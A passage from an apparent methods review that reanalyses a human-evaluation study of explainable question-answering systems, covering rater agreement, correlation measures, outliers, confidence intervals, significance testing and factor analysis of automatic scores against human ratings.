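Utility and consistency are different qualities, although each real system's average ratings for the two differ by no more than about half a point. The difference is clear for random answers with annotated sentences. Participants gave these explanations 5.4 for utility, because good evidence exposes a bad answer, but only 2.1 for consistency, because the answer had nothing to do with the evidence. If participants had been asked only whether an explanation was "good", it would be unclear which quality they had rated.

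Usability tracked consistency here, not utility. The explanations helped people spot the wrong answers with fairly low mental effort (4.6), yet the system's usability score was only 20.8. This is reasonable, since a system that is nearly always wrong is of little use even if people can easily tell. Mental effort was highest (7.8) when the answers were right but the sentences were irrelevant, which left participants with a believable answer and nothing to check it against.

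Correctness ratings also depend on the explanation. Three of the synthetic systems gave the same annotated answers with different explanations. Participants rated 96% of these answers correct when the explanation was the annotated sentences, 80% when it was all the sentences and 66% when it was random sentences. The gap between 96% and 66% is 37 ratings out of 125. No participant gave more than 25 of the 125, so one unusually suspicious person could not have caused that gap alone, but could have caused the drop to 80%. One participant described the attitude behind such ratings: "My default answer is incorrect, until the system proves it to be true."

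Some participants were less strict. Under the instructions, they had little reason to accept any answer shown with random sentences, but participants accepted two thirds of the annotated answers shown this way and only 2% of the random answers. They presumably relied on their own knowledge, or on whether the answer was at least the right kind of thing, such as a year for a question about a date.

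Because ratings depend on explanations, they can also reverse the order of two systems. FE2H on ALBERT got some answers wrong (its answer-F1 was 0.844), but participants accepted 88% of its answers. They accepted only 80% of the annotated answers when these came with 41 sentences. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it shows how answer-F1 could correlate poorly with correctness ratings without being flawed itself. Developers who want to test an answer-level score by itself should show raters the reference answer, or at least give every system's answers the same explanation.

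The ratings also make it even more likely that the suspiciously low LocA of S2G-large was miscalculated. That score implied that nearly four fifths of the system's answers were missing from its explanations. Yet the participants who rated it gave it 6.1 for both utility and consistency, about the same as the annotated output, and they are unlikely to have done so if most of the explanations had left out the answer. DecompRC had the lowest utility and consistency of any real system, which fits the idea that its low LocA is partly genuine.

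### How far the raters agreed

The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the answers or explanations rated, rather than from chance or from who rated them. If reliability is low, even an excellent automatic score will correlate poorly with the ratings.

Schuff and colleagues report how far participants agreed with one another, using weighted κ (kappa):

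κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Weighted κ measures agreement between raters, counting a five-point difference on the seven-point scale more heavily than a one-point difference. A κ of 1 is complete agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The values were 0.42 for correctness, 0.30 for utility and 0.33 for consistency. If the correctness value covers all fifteen systems together, two people judging the same output agreed about 76% of the time, compared with 59% expected by chance.

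Researchers often take such values as a sign of bad data. Schuff and colleagues reply that they wanted to relate the scores to people's subjective opinions, not to produce clean labels, and that ratings should vary if opinions do. This is a fair answer for utility. A reader who knows where Ghanzi is needs less help than one who has never heard of it, so there is no reason for them to give the same rating.

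It is less convincing for correctness, where at most one of two people who disagree can be right. Some of that disagreement may come from the two-option scale, since one participant complained that many things were only "probably" true. Some may also come from carelessness, which κ cannot distinguish from honest differences of opinion. Asking each participant to rate a few outputs twice would help, because people with a settled opinion should mostly repeat it.

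### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Whatever its cause, disagreement lowers correlations. The standard formula for this effect, called attenuation, is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of ratings)

An automatic score comes out the same every time for the same output, so its reliability in this sense is 1. Averaging over several raters makes the ratings more reliable, because individual quirks partly cancel. If r is the reliability of one person's ratings, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k people:

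reliability of average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The table below uses the κ of 0.30 for utility as r and a hypothetical true correlation of 0.70 between a score and utility.

| People rating each output | Reliability of their average | Correlation observed if the true one is 0.70 | Highest correlation any score could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
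| 5 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

With one rater per output, a fairly good automatic score would look mediocre and a perfect one would reach only 0.55. Most of the improvement comes from adding the first few raters. These need not all be human, although people seem to help more. In *Acorn* (2024), a benchmark for automatic evaluation of written explanations, adding the language model GPT-4 to two human raters helped, but less than adding another person.

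Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the reliability estimates the true correlation. With five raters per output, an observed correlation of 0.40 would become 0.40 / √0.68, or about 0.48. But κ only roughly approximates reliability. It can fall when one rater is always a point stricter than another, even if both rank the outputs identically, and a value that is too low makes the correction too large. With an observed correlation of 0.60 and a reliability of 0.30, the formula returns 1.10, which is impossible for a correlation. The formula was also designed for Pearson correlations and holds only loosely for rank correlations such as Kendall's τ.

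The row for five people does not describe the leaderboard study either, because although five people rated each system, usually only one or two rated any particular output. A system's average is reliable if five other people, each with their own 25 questions, would have arrived at a similar one, and κ does not measure this. Whether they would also find the same differences between systems depends on how large those differences are. For consistency, three synthetic systems average below 2.5 and all the others 5.0 or more, and another group of participants would almost certainly find the same gap. The real systems all lie between 5.0 and 6.3. HGN is ahead of FE2H on ALBERT by 6.28 to 6.26, or three points in total over 125 ratings, and slightly different ratings from a single participant could have reversed the order.

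## Correlating scores with ratings

A developer with an average score and an average rating for each system can check whether both rank the systems in the same order. For the leaderboard systems, the result depends heavily on whether the five synthetic systems are included.

### Kendall's τ

Schuff and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ (tau), which compares systems two at a time. A pair of systems is concordant if the score and the rating favour the same system, and discordant if they favour different ones. For example, AMGN has a higher joint-F1 than GRN (0.742 against 0.585), but participants gave its explanations a lower utility rating (5.6 against 5.8), so this pair is discordant. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties:

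τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

τ is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if there are as many discordant pairs as concordant ones. A τ of 0.5 means that the score and the rating disagree about a quarter of the pairs.

Two systems with the same average rating form a tie, which counts neither for nor against the score. The usual correction, called τ-b, takes ties out of the denominator. If P is the number of all pairs, Tₛ the number tied on the score and Tᵣ the number tied on the rating, then:

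τ-b = (C − D) / √((P − Tₛ) × (P − Tᵣ))

Kendall's τ-b works well for system averages, which rarely tie unless they are rounded, but less well for single answers. Exact match and correctness ratings each have only two values, so most pairs of answers are tied, and τ-b does not count it as an agreement when a score correctly ties two equally good answers. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) describes an alternative from machine translation that counts correctly predicted ties as agreements.

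τ also ignores the size of differences. Spearman's ρ (rho) is similar in this respect, since it replaces the values with ranks and correlates the ranks. Pearson's r uses the values themselves and measures how close the points lie to a straight line. The organisers of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which tests automatic scores for translations every year, replaced Spearman with Pearson in 2014. According to Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, rank correlation had punished scores too harshly for reversing systems that were almost equally good. But Pearson gives great weight to extreme values, and it treats the step from 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale as equal to the step from 5 to 6, which may not be how people use the scale. A rank correlation is the safer choice for such ratings.

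### Answers, sessions and systems

A correlation also depends on whether each data point is a single answer with its explanation, one participant's session, or a whole system.

At the system level, researchers average each system's scores and ratings, then correlate the averages. Averaging removes much of the noise, so a score that picks the better of two answers only slightly more often than chance may still rank systems well over thousands of questions. In *CUS-QA* (2025), which tests questions about local knowledge, simple word-overlap scores reached system-level correlations above 0.85 with correctness ratings on text questions but were worse at judging single answers. Averaging does not remove errors that affect all of one system's scores, such as the probable miscalculation of S2G-large's LocA.

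A high system-level correlation justifies using a score to choose between systems like the ones tested, but hiding individual answers from users because of their low scores requires a high correlation at the answer level.

Researchers can calculate answer-level correlations by pooling all the outputs, or by comparing only outputs for the same question and averaging the results. Pooled correlations also reflect differences in difficulty between questions. Dilanni and Deutsch examined a deliberately useless translation score, computed only from the source sentence, which gave every translation of that sentence the same mark. Its correlation with human ratings was 0 within sentences, as it should be, but 0.26 over the pooled translations. That was higher than the 0.15 of BLEU, a standard score that does take the translation into account, presumably because the useless score reflected how hard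 each sentence was to translate. Similarly, in question answering, a program that estimated the difficulty of each question could predict correctness ratings without using the answers.

Comparing outputs within each question avoids this but leaves few data points per question. Dilanni and Deutsch point out that if all translations of a sentence are perfect except one with a trivial error, that one becomes an extreme outlier in the Pearson correlation. They propose taking the differences between outputs for the same input and pooling them over all inputs.

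Schuff and colleagues report correlations "per HIT", Mechanical Turk's term for one job done by one worker. Each of the 75 sessions is therefore presumably a data point that pairs one participant's ratings with the scores of the system they used. This suits usability and mental effort, which participants rated only once. The correlations show whether people who use a higher-scoring system rate it more highly. They are likely to be lower than correlations between system averages, because a single participant's ratings also reflect how strict that person is.

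The choice of data point also affects statistical significance. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) correlates automatic scores with human ratings of generated text, using both systems and sentences as data points. Only one correlation was significant across systems, while all were significant across sentences, although most of these were only moderate. More data points make it easier to show that a correlation is not zero, but a score with a significant correlation can still be of little use.

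### The published correlations

The table gives some of the correlations from Schuff and colleagues' heat map. They reversed the signs for mental effort and completion time, so a positive value always means that higher scores go with a better experience.

| Score | Correctness | Utility | Consistency | Usability | Less effort | Less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-F1 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.29 | −0.11 | 0.03 |
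| Supporting-fact F1 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Joint-F1 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| LocA | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| Number of words | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.12 |
| Number of sentences | −0.15 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.12 | −0.05 |

The full heat map shows 90 correlations between fifteen scores and six human measures. Only six reach 0.50, all involving a joint score, and the highest is 0.56, between joint-F1 and consistency. Schuff and colleagues conclude that scores and ratings are only weakly related.

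That is a little too pessimistic, because τ is usually lower than other correlation coefficients. If both measures are normally distributed, a τ of 0.5 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.71. Schuff and colleagues compare their results with Spearman correlations of 0.29 and 0.39 from studies of written explanations, but their own best results would be considerably higher if they were also expressed as Spearman correlations. Disagreement between participants also lowers the τ values.

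The more serious problem is that joint-F1 does not specifically measure explanation quality. It correlates almost as strongly with correctness (0.52) as with consistency, and clearly more strongly with correctness than with utility (0.37). Supporting-fact F1 correlates slightly more strongly with the two explanation ratings, consistency and utility, than with correctness, but none of the three correlations exceeds 0.35.

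The two length scores show that tiny differences between systems can change τ a lot. The scores measure almost the same thing, yet their correlations with utility are 0.26 and 0.00. Participants found the explanations from the two synthetic systems with random sentences the least useful. These two systems display more sentences than nine of the ten real systems but fewer words than seven of them. The differences are only a fraction of a sentence or a few words, but they move both systems a long way in the ranking.

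### Recalculating from the system averages

The correlations between whole systems can be worked out from the published averages. For joint-F1 and utility, the pairs are:

| Pairs | Concordant | Discordant | Tied on utility | Tied on joint-F1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between two real systems | 19 | 16 | 10 | 0 | 45 |
| Involving a synthetic system | 50 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| All | 69 | 23 | 12 | 1 | 105 |

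For all fifteen systems, τ = (69 − 23) / √(104 × 93) = 0.47. For the ten real systems, τ = (19 − 16) / √(45 × 35) = 0.08. Nearly all of the agreement comes from pairs that include a synthetic system. For two real systems, joint-F1 was little better than chance at predicting which one's explanations people found more useful.

The same calculation for three scores and three ratings gives:

| Score | Systems | Correctness | Utility | Consistency |
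|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-F1 | All 15 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Answer-F1 | Ten real | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Supporting-fact F1 | All 15 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Supporting-fact F1 | Ten real | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Joint-F1 | All 15 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Joint-F1 | Ten real | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

These values are approximate because the published utility and consistency averages have only one decimal place. Five real systems share a utility of 6.3, which accounts for all ten ties between real systems. Depending on how unrounded averages would break those ties, the τ of 0.08 could be anywhere from −0.16 to 0.29. The current table gives SAE an average consistency of 5.9. If it were 5.8, joint-F1's 0.41 would rise to 0.46.

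The correctness column uses the percentages from the first version of the paper because the later averages for AMGN and DecompRC are evidently half what they should be. Using those two averages as printed would lower the correlation between answer-F1 and correctness over the ten real systems from 0.58 to 0.38. Over the other eight systems, the printed averages give a correlation of 0.65.

For the real systems, all three scores correlated best with correctness, even supporting-fact F1, which does not measure the answer. Answer-F1 predicted the ratings of explanations as well as supporting-fact F1 did. The ten systems rank in the same order by joint-F1 and answer-F1, except for GRN and DecompRC, so joint-F1 could hardly have predicted the ratings better than answer-F1 did.

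The synthetic systems do reveal a difference between joint-F1 and answer-F1. Across all fifteen systems, joint-F1 has a correlation of 0.66 with consistency, compared with only 0.25 for answer-F1, largely because answer-F1 gives a perfect score to annotated answers paired with random sentences. Joint-F1 can evidently detect explanations unrelated to the question, but developers comparing competitive systems will seldom need it for that.

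### Extreme systems and narrow ranges

Mathur and colleagues found the same pattern, more strongly, in the 2019 WMT results. YiSi-2 is a score that compares a translation with the original sentence instead of a reference translation. Over 22 English-to-German systems, its Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.92. Two of the systems were far worse than the rest, and without them the correlation was −0.01, so YiSi-2 separated those two from the others but did not track human ratings among the remaining twenty.

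DecompRC has a similar effect on the leaderboard results. It has the lowest joint-F1 and the lowest utility of any real system, and the correlations between the two change a great deal without it:

| Systems | Kendall's τ | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Ten real | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Nine real, without DecompRC | −0.20 | −0.07 |

Without the synthetic systems, the Pearson correlation is 0.63, but this doesn't settle the question because nearly all of the correlation comes from one system, DecompRC. Kendall's τ is less vulnerable because DecompRC appears in only nine of the 45 pairs, but all nine are concordant, so DecompRC still raises τ.

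Whether to remove such a system is a matter of judgment. Participants did find DecompRC's explanations less useful, so joint-F1 correctly ranks it last. But that one result reveals little about how well joint-F1 ranks the other nine systems. Reporting the correlation both with and without the outlier is better than choosing one.

Mathur and colleagues also give a rule for identifying outliers that does not depend on a researcher's impression:

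1. Find the median human rating of the systems.
2. Calculate how far each system is from the median, take the median of those distances and multiply it by 1.483.
3. Remove any system whose distance from the median rating is more than 2.5 times the result.

The outlier rule uses medians because an extreme system would distort an average and a standard deviation. Applying it to the utility ratings of all fifteen leaderboard systems removes DecompRC and the two systems with random sentences, which lowers Joint-F1's τ with utility from 0.47 to 0.20. The rule uses only the human ratings because a system with high human ratings and a low automatic score is evidence against the score and should stay in.

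Outliers can also lower a correlation. YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one poor English-to-Russian system, and its correlation for that language pair was −0.77 with the system and 0.13 without it. On the leaderboard, the synthetic systems lower answer-F1's correlation with correctness from 0.58 to 0.46, because participants rejected many annotated answers that came with poor explanations. S2G-large, whose low LocA is doubtful, also lowers LocA's correlation with consistency, which is 0.28 over the ten real systems and 0.49 without S2G-large. Joint-F1's correlation with consistency changes less, from 0.41 to 0.44. If the low LocA is a mistake and S2G-large is excluded, LocA therefore has a higher correlation than joint-F1 instead of a lower one.

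Even a good score can correlate weakly with human ratings when the systems are similar in quality, because their order then depends more on chance, such as which participants rated them. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compares automatic scores with expert ratings of machine translations of the ancient physician Galen. For one text, the translations were nearly all good, with an average rating of 95.2 and a standard deviation of 4.8, and no automatic score correlated significantly with the ratings. For another, the quality varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26.2, and one score reached a correlation of 0.85. Likewise, *References Matter* (2025) reports generally lower correlations for summaries by language models than for those by older systems. In both cases the texts also differed in other ways, so the narrower range of quality may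 not fully explain the lower correlations.

A standard formula shows how much a narrow range alone should matter. Suppose that the relation between score and rating is a straight line, with the same scatter everywhere. If the score's standard deviation in a smaller group is u times its value in the full group, a Pearson correlation of r becomes:

r in the smaller group = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

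Joint-F1 correlates with utility at r = 0.76 across all fifteen systems. Among the nine real systems without DecompRC, joint-F1 varies only about a fifth as much (u = 0.21), so the formula predicts a correlation of just 0.24 even if joint-F1 is as good a guide to these nine as to the whole set. The observed correlation is lower, at −0.07, but nine systems are too few to distinguish it from 0.24.

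Mathur and colleagues show how unstable correlations are in such small groups. Among German-to-English systems, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 for those ranked first to fourth.

### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the correlation one would find with many more systems of the same kind. The quickest way to calculate one is the Fisher transformation, which needs only the correlation and the number of systems. For joint-F1 and utility, it gives a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.72 over all fifteen systems and −0.42 to 0.54 over the ten real ones. For real systems, then, joint-F1 could be anything from a fairly good score to a misleading one.

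Even these intervals may be too narrow. The method assumes normally distributed data, and ratings bunched near the top of a seven-point scale are nothing like that. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, recommend bootstrapping instead, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data:

1. Draw as many systems as there are in the study, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
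2. Draw the questions (in their case, documents to summarise) in the same way.
3. Calculate the correlation for the selected systems and questions.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000, and discard the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the results. The rest span the 95% interval.

Leaving out step 1 gives an interval that applies only to these systems. Deutsch and colleagues split the systems and documents of three datasets in half, calculated an interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. A 95% interval should do so about 95% of the time. Intervals from resampling only documents contained the correlation in 58% to 70% of trials at the system level, and those from resampling both systems and documents contained it in 82% to 98%. The choice of systems contributed more uncertainty than the choice of documents.

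This makes Schuff and colleagues' check on the number of questions less reassuring than it seems, because it kept both the systems and the participants fixed. More questions would not have made up for having only ten real systems.

Bootstrapping the leaderboard ratings would also require resampling participants, because each person's 25 ratings all reflect how strict that person is. The simplest way is to draw whole sessions, keeping each session's ratings together. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), which compares an audio model's ratings of voice assistants with people's, does this with the eight ratings in each session.

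Automatic scores are easy to collect, and having more of them helps somewhat. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) shows that confidence intervals narrow when researchers calculate each system's automatic score from the whole test set instead of only the items that people rated. Schuff and colleagues' published averages already use the whole test set, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the ratings and the small number of systems.

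Wide intervals are common even in larger studies. For ROUGE-2, a standard score for summaries, Deutsch and colleagues found a system-level τ interval of −0.09 to 0.84 on a dataset with 16 systems and 100 documents. At the low end, ROUGE-2 would order 54% of pairs of systems differently from people, and at the high end about 9%. On a different dataset with 58 systems, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74.

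### Testing many correlations

With 90 correlations in a heat map, four or five would pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by chance even if none of the scores were related to the ratings. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which for 90 gives about 0.0006. It is strict here because several of the scores are almost copies of one another, so the tests overlap. Schuff and colleagues applied the correction, and 31 of the 90 correlations remained significant, none of them involving mental effort or completion time.

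The correction does not account for the 75 sessions coming from only fifteen systems. Five participants who used the same system are not independent evidence about how joint-F1 behaves across systems. In the heat map, the correlation between joint-F1 and utility is significant at the 0.001 level after correction. With the fifteen systems as data points, the p-value is about 0.02 before any correction, far above 0.0006. The published significance levels are therefore reasonable evidence about more participants using these fifteen systems, but not about new systems.

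To show that one score is better than another, researchers need to test the difference between their correlations. It is not enough that one correlation is significant and the other is not, and two scores can differ significantly even if their confidence intervals overlap. Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test. It puts both scores on the same scale, swaps them at random for about half of the outputs, and recalculates the difference between their correlations with the ratings. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of random differences that are larger than the observed one. In their simulations, this test detected real differences more often than bootstrapping or the test that WMT used.

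## Factor analysis of scores and ratings together

Joint-F1 correlates with people's ratings of correctness, consistency and usability, but these three correlations may not be independent. People who believe a system's answers may simply rate everything else about it higher. A correlation between one score and one rating can't show whether this is happening. Factor analysis uses all the correlations together, including those between two scores or two ratings, to estimate the smallest number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could produce them.

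Schuff and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 20 scores and ratings from the leaderboard study. They did not find the factor a developer would hope for, one that connects explanation-level scores with ratings of explanations but not with ratings of answers. They also concluded that joint-F1 shares no factor with any human rating, but their own correlations contradict this.

### The model

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, set out the standard model and applied it to the results of 60 language models on 44 benchmarks. Every measure first goes onto the same scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is then:

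x = Λf + ε

Here x is the list of one system's values on all the measures, and f is the list of its values on the factors. Λ (lambda) is a table of loadings, with a row for each measure and a column for each factor. ε (epsilon) is the part of each measure that the factors don't explain, including chance variation.

If the factors are uncorrelated and so are the ε terms, the correlations between the measures have a simple form:

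R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

R is the table of correlations, Λᵀ is Λ with its rows and columns exchanged, and Ψ (psi) contains the variance that belongs to each measure alone. Under this formula, the correlation between any two measures is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. If a score has loadings of 0.8 on an answer factor and 0.3 on an explanation factor, and a rating has loadings of 0.5 and 0.6 on the same factors, their correlation should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58.

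The communality of a measure is the share of its variance that the factors explain, and it equals the sum of the measure's squared loadings. The score in this example has a communality of 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.73, so the factors don't explain the other 27% of its variance.

### From correlations to factors

Before extracting factors, researchers check that the measures are correlated enough for factor analysis. Bartlett's test checks whether all the true correlations could be zero. The Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin measure (KMO) compares the correlations with partial correlations, which are the correlations between two measures after controlling for all the others. It is close to 1 when many measures vary together. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reports a KMO of 0.893 for seven ratings of counterfactual explanations, which describe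 what would have had to be different for a system to decide otherwise.

Choosing the number of factors is harder. Most methods use eigenvalues, which give the variance along each successive dimension of the data, in units of one measure's variance. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a factor should account for more variance than a single measure does. Parallel analysis keeps factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from random data of the same size. The number of factors also depends on the data. Maimon and colleagues settled on eight factors for their 44 benchmarks, while Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, report a single general factor for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

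The next step is to estimate the loadings. Principal axis factoring starts with a guess at each communality, finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations, calculates new communalities from them, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Maximum likelihood instead finds the loadings that make the observed data most probable.

These loadings are not unique. Rotating the factors, like turning the axes of a graph, changes the loadings but leaves ΛΛᵀ and every predicted correlation the same. For example, a measure with loadings of 0.6 on two factors has a communality of 0.72. After a 45-degree rotation, its loadings could be 0.85 and 0, with the same communality. Researchers therefore choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret. The usual choice, varimax, moves each squared loading towards either a high value or zero while keeping the factors uncorrelated.

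Oblique rotations, such as promax and oblimin, let the factors correlate. The formula then becomes R = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ, where Φ (phi) holds the correlations between factors. Correlated factors are usually more realistic for question answering, since systems with better answers tend to have better explanations too. Varimax can represent this connection only by giving measures loadings on several factors, so the smaller loadings matter. A varimax loading is also the correlation between the measure and the factor, but an oblique loading isn't, so readers need Φ as well.

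Finally, researchers name each factor after the measures with the highest loadings on it. The name is an interpretation and does not change the numbers.

### Four factors on the leaderboard

Schuff and colleagues included fifteen automatic scores and five human measures in their factor analysis: correctness, utility, consistency, usability and completion time. Mental effort does not appear in their loading table. They tried 14 methods of choosing the number of factors, which gave results from 1 to 19. The most common result was four factors, given by four methods: Kaiser's rule, parallel analysis, optimal coordinates and one called beta.

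Only four of the 14 methods support four factors. Those four are not independent, since at least three of them start from the same eigenvalues. Four factors is still a reasonable choice for describing the data.

After a varimax rotation, the loadings were as follows. The names of the factors are descriptive labels added here.

| Factor | Automatic scores | Human measures |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Answer exact match 0.98, F1 0.97, recall 0.97, precision 0.97 | Correctness 0.80 |
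| Supporting facts | Supporting-fact exact match 0.97, F1 0.89, precision 0.83, recall 0.82; joint exact match 0.58, joint-F1 0.55 | None |
| Ratings | Joint recall 0.64, LocA 0.56, joint precision 0.53 | Consistency 0.79, usability 0.74, utility 0.63, completion time 0.24 |
| Length | Number of words 0.95, number of sentences 0.95 | None |

Schuff and colleagues conclude that answer-level scores reflect people's correctness ratings. They also conclude that no explanation-related score corresponds to a particular human rating, and that joint-F1 shares no factor with any human rating. They suggest that joint recall, LocA and joint precision may capture perceived explanation quality better than joint-F1.

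The conclusion about answers holds up fairly well. The loadings imply a correlation of 0.80 × 0.97 = 0.78 between correctness and answer-F1. Over the ten real systems, the Pearson correlation between the published averages is 0.76 (using the correctness figures from the paper's first version), so the relationship holds without the synthetic systems. However, it requires explanations of similar quality. Over the thirteen systems that did not give random answers, the correlation is only 0.12, mainly because participants rejected many annotated answers that came with irrelevant or excessive sentences.

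### Joint-F1 and the missing loadings

The conclusion about joint-F1 is much weaker because the published table gives only one loading for each measure, omitting 60 of the 80 loadings. Presumably Schuff and colleagues kept the highest loading in each row, so joint-F1's loading on the ratings factor could be as high as 0.55.

If the missing loadings were all close to zero, measures on different factors would be uncorrelated. The table below compares the correlations implied by the printed loadings with those in the heat map. The last column gives approximate Pearson correlations, calculated from Kendall's τ with the formula r = sin(πτ/2), which is exact only for normally distributed data.

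| Pair | Implied by printed loadings | τ in the heat map | Approximate Pearson r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and answer-F1 | 0.80 × 0.97 = 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Utility and LocA | 0.63 × 0.56 = 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Consistency and LocA | 0.79 × 0.56 = 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Correctness and joint-F1 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Utility and joint-F1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Consistency and joint-F1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

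The implied values for LocA are about right, but those for joint-F1 are far off. Joint-F1 has the highest correlation with consistency of any score in the heat map, and a measure that correlates that strongly with the ratings must share some factor with them. The printed loadings also imply that joint-F1 is unrelated to joint precision, even though joint precision is one of the two quantities used to calculate it.

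Joint-F1's loading on the ratings factor is not printed, but it is probably between about 0.4 and 0.55. Joint-F1 is nearly a function of joint precision and joint recall, so the four factors should account for most of its variance, say 90%. Its one printed loading, 0.55, accounts for only 30% (0.55²). If no other loading is higher than 0.55, the remaining 60% requires loadings of about 0.55 on two more factors or about 0.45 on all three. Joint-F1 is unlikely to have a high loading on length, since it correlates with length at only about −0.34 across the fifteen systems.

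Joint precision's loading on that factor is 0.53. The apparent contrast between joint-F1, which was grouped with the supporting-fact scores, and joint precision, which was grouped with the ratings, could therefore reflect a difference of only a few hundredths in their loadings. The table gives developers no good reason to prefer joint precision. Schuff's dissertation repeats the table, again with one loading per measure.

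Completion time has only one printed loading, 0.24. If that is its highest loading, the four factors together explain at most 4 × 0.24² = 23% of its variance. Most of the variation in how long participants took would then come from something the other measures did not capture.

### How the choice of scores and systems shaped the factors

Three of the four factors were almost inevitable because four of the scores are computed from the same answers, four are computed from the same supporting facts, and the two length scores are nearly duplicates. Each of these groups would have formed a factor even if every participant had answered at random. The model assumes that the factors account for every connection between the measures, but scores that share a formula also share errors. For example, an extra word in a system's answers lowers both precision and F1.

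Only the human ratings, LocA and the joint scores were uncertain in which factors they would load on. For example, correctness could have loaded on the same factor as the other ratings, so the fact that it did not is informative.

The synthetic systems also helped to separate the answer factor from the supporting-fact factor. Among the ten real systems, good answers and good supporting facts mostly go together. The Pearson correlation between answer-F1 and supporting-fact F1 is 0.61, or 0.78 without DecompRC, whose explanations are unusually poor. Schuff and colleagues built the synthetic systems to break that connection. Over all fifteen systems, the correlation is 0.06, which suits a rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated.

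Including the synthetic systems was still reasonable, because an analysis of ten real systems alone might have found one broad factor of general quality without showing whether people respond to answers or explanations. But the two factors are uncorrelated because of the study's design, and readers should not treat this as a property of question-answering systems.

The same caution applies to the answer factor, because including the two systems that gave random answers raises the correlation between average answer-F1 and average correctness from 0.12 to 0.91. Kendall's τ limits the influence of such extremes, which may be why the heat map shows a weaker connection between the two measures than the loadings do.

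### Sessions or systems

A factor analysis needs many more rows of data than measures. Schuff and colleagues do not say what their rows were. They seem to have used the 75 sessions as rows for the correlations in the heat map, and may have done the same for the factor analysis.

The rows seem more likely to have been sessions than the fifteen systems. Fifteen rows can vary in at most 14 independent directions, so some of the 20 measures would have been exact combinations of others, and neither the KMO nor ordinary maximum likelihood estimates can be calculated from such data. One of the selection methods also suggested 19 factors, which would make little sense with 14 directions.

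Common rules of thumb call for five or ten rows per measure, but 75 sessions give fewer than four. Very high loadings, like those of the answer-level scores, can be estimated from small samples, but loadings around 0.55 are much less certain, so the difference between 0.53 and 0.55 is meaningless here.

The sample size of 75 also overstates the data behind the correlations among the automatic scores, unless Schuff and colleagues calculated those scores separately for each participant's 25 questions. If they didn't, all five people who used a system have identical values on all fifteen scores, and the correlations rest on only fifteen systems.

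Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, dealt with the same problem openly. The study gave 25 language models a questionnaire about their own behaviour 30 times each. Contreras weighted the repeated runs so that each model counted once, reported an effective sample size of 25, and repeated the analysis on the models' averages. This is still a small sample for a questionnaire with 240 items.

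### Measures that share a method

Consistency, usability and utility may have formed a factor because good explanations raise all three, or because each participant gave all three ratings, on seven-point scales, in one session. A participant who is generous, or who liked the system early, will give higher ratings throughout.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats every measure as a combination of a trait, which is the quality the researcher wants to measure, and a method, which is how the researcher measures it. Two measures can correlate because they share a trait or because they share a method. In one of the paper's examples, from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The children's ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but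 their ratings of courtesy correlated with the test of courtesy at only 0.13. The high correlation reflected how children rate their classmates more than it reflected courtesy or honesty.

To separate traits from methods, Campbell and Fiske measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare the correlations. They set four requirements:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially. This is convergent validity.
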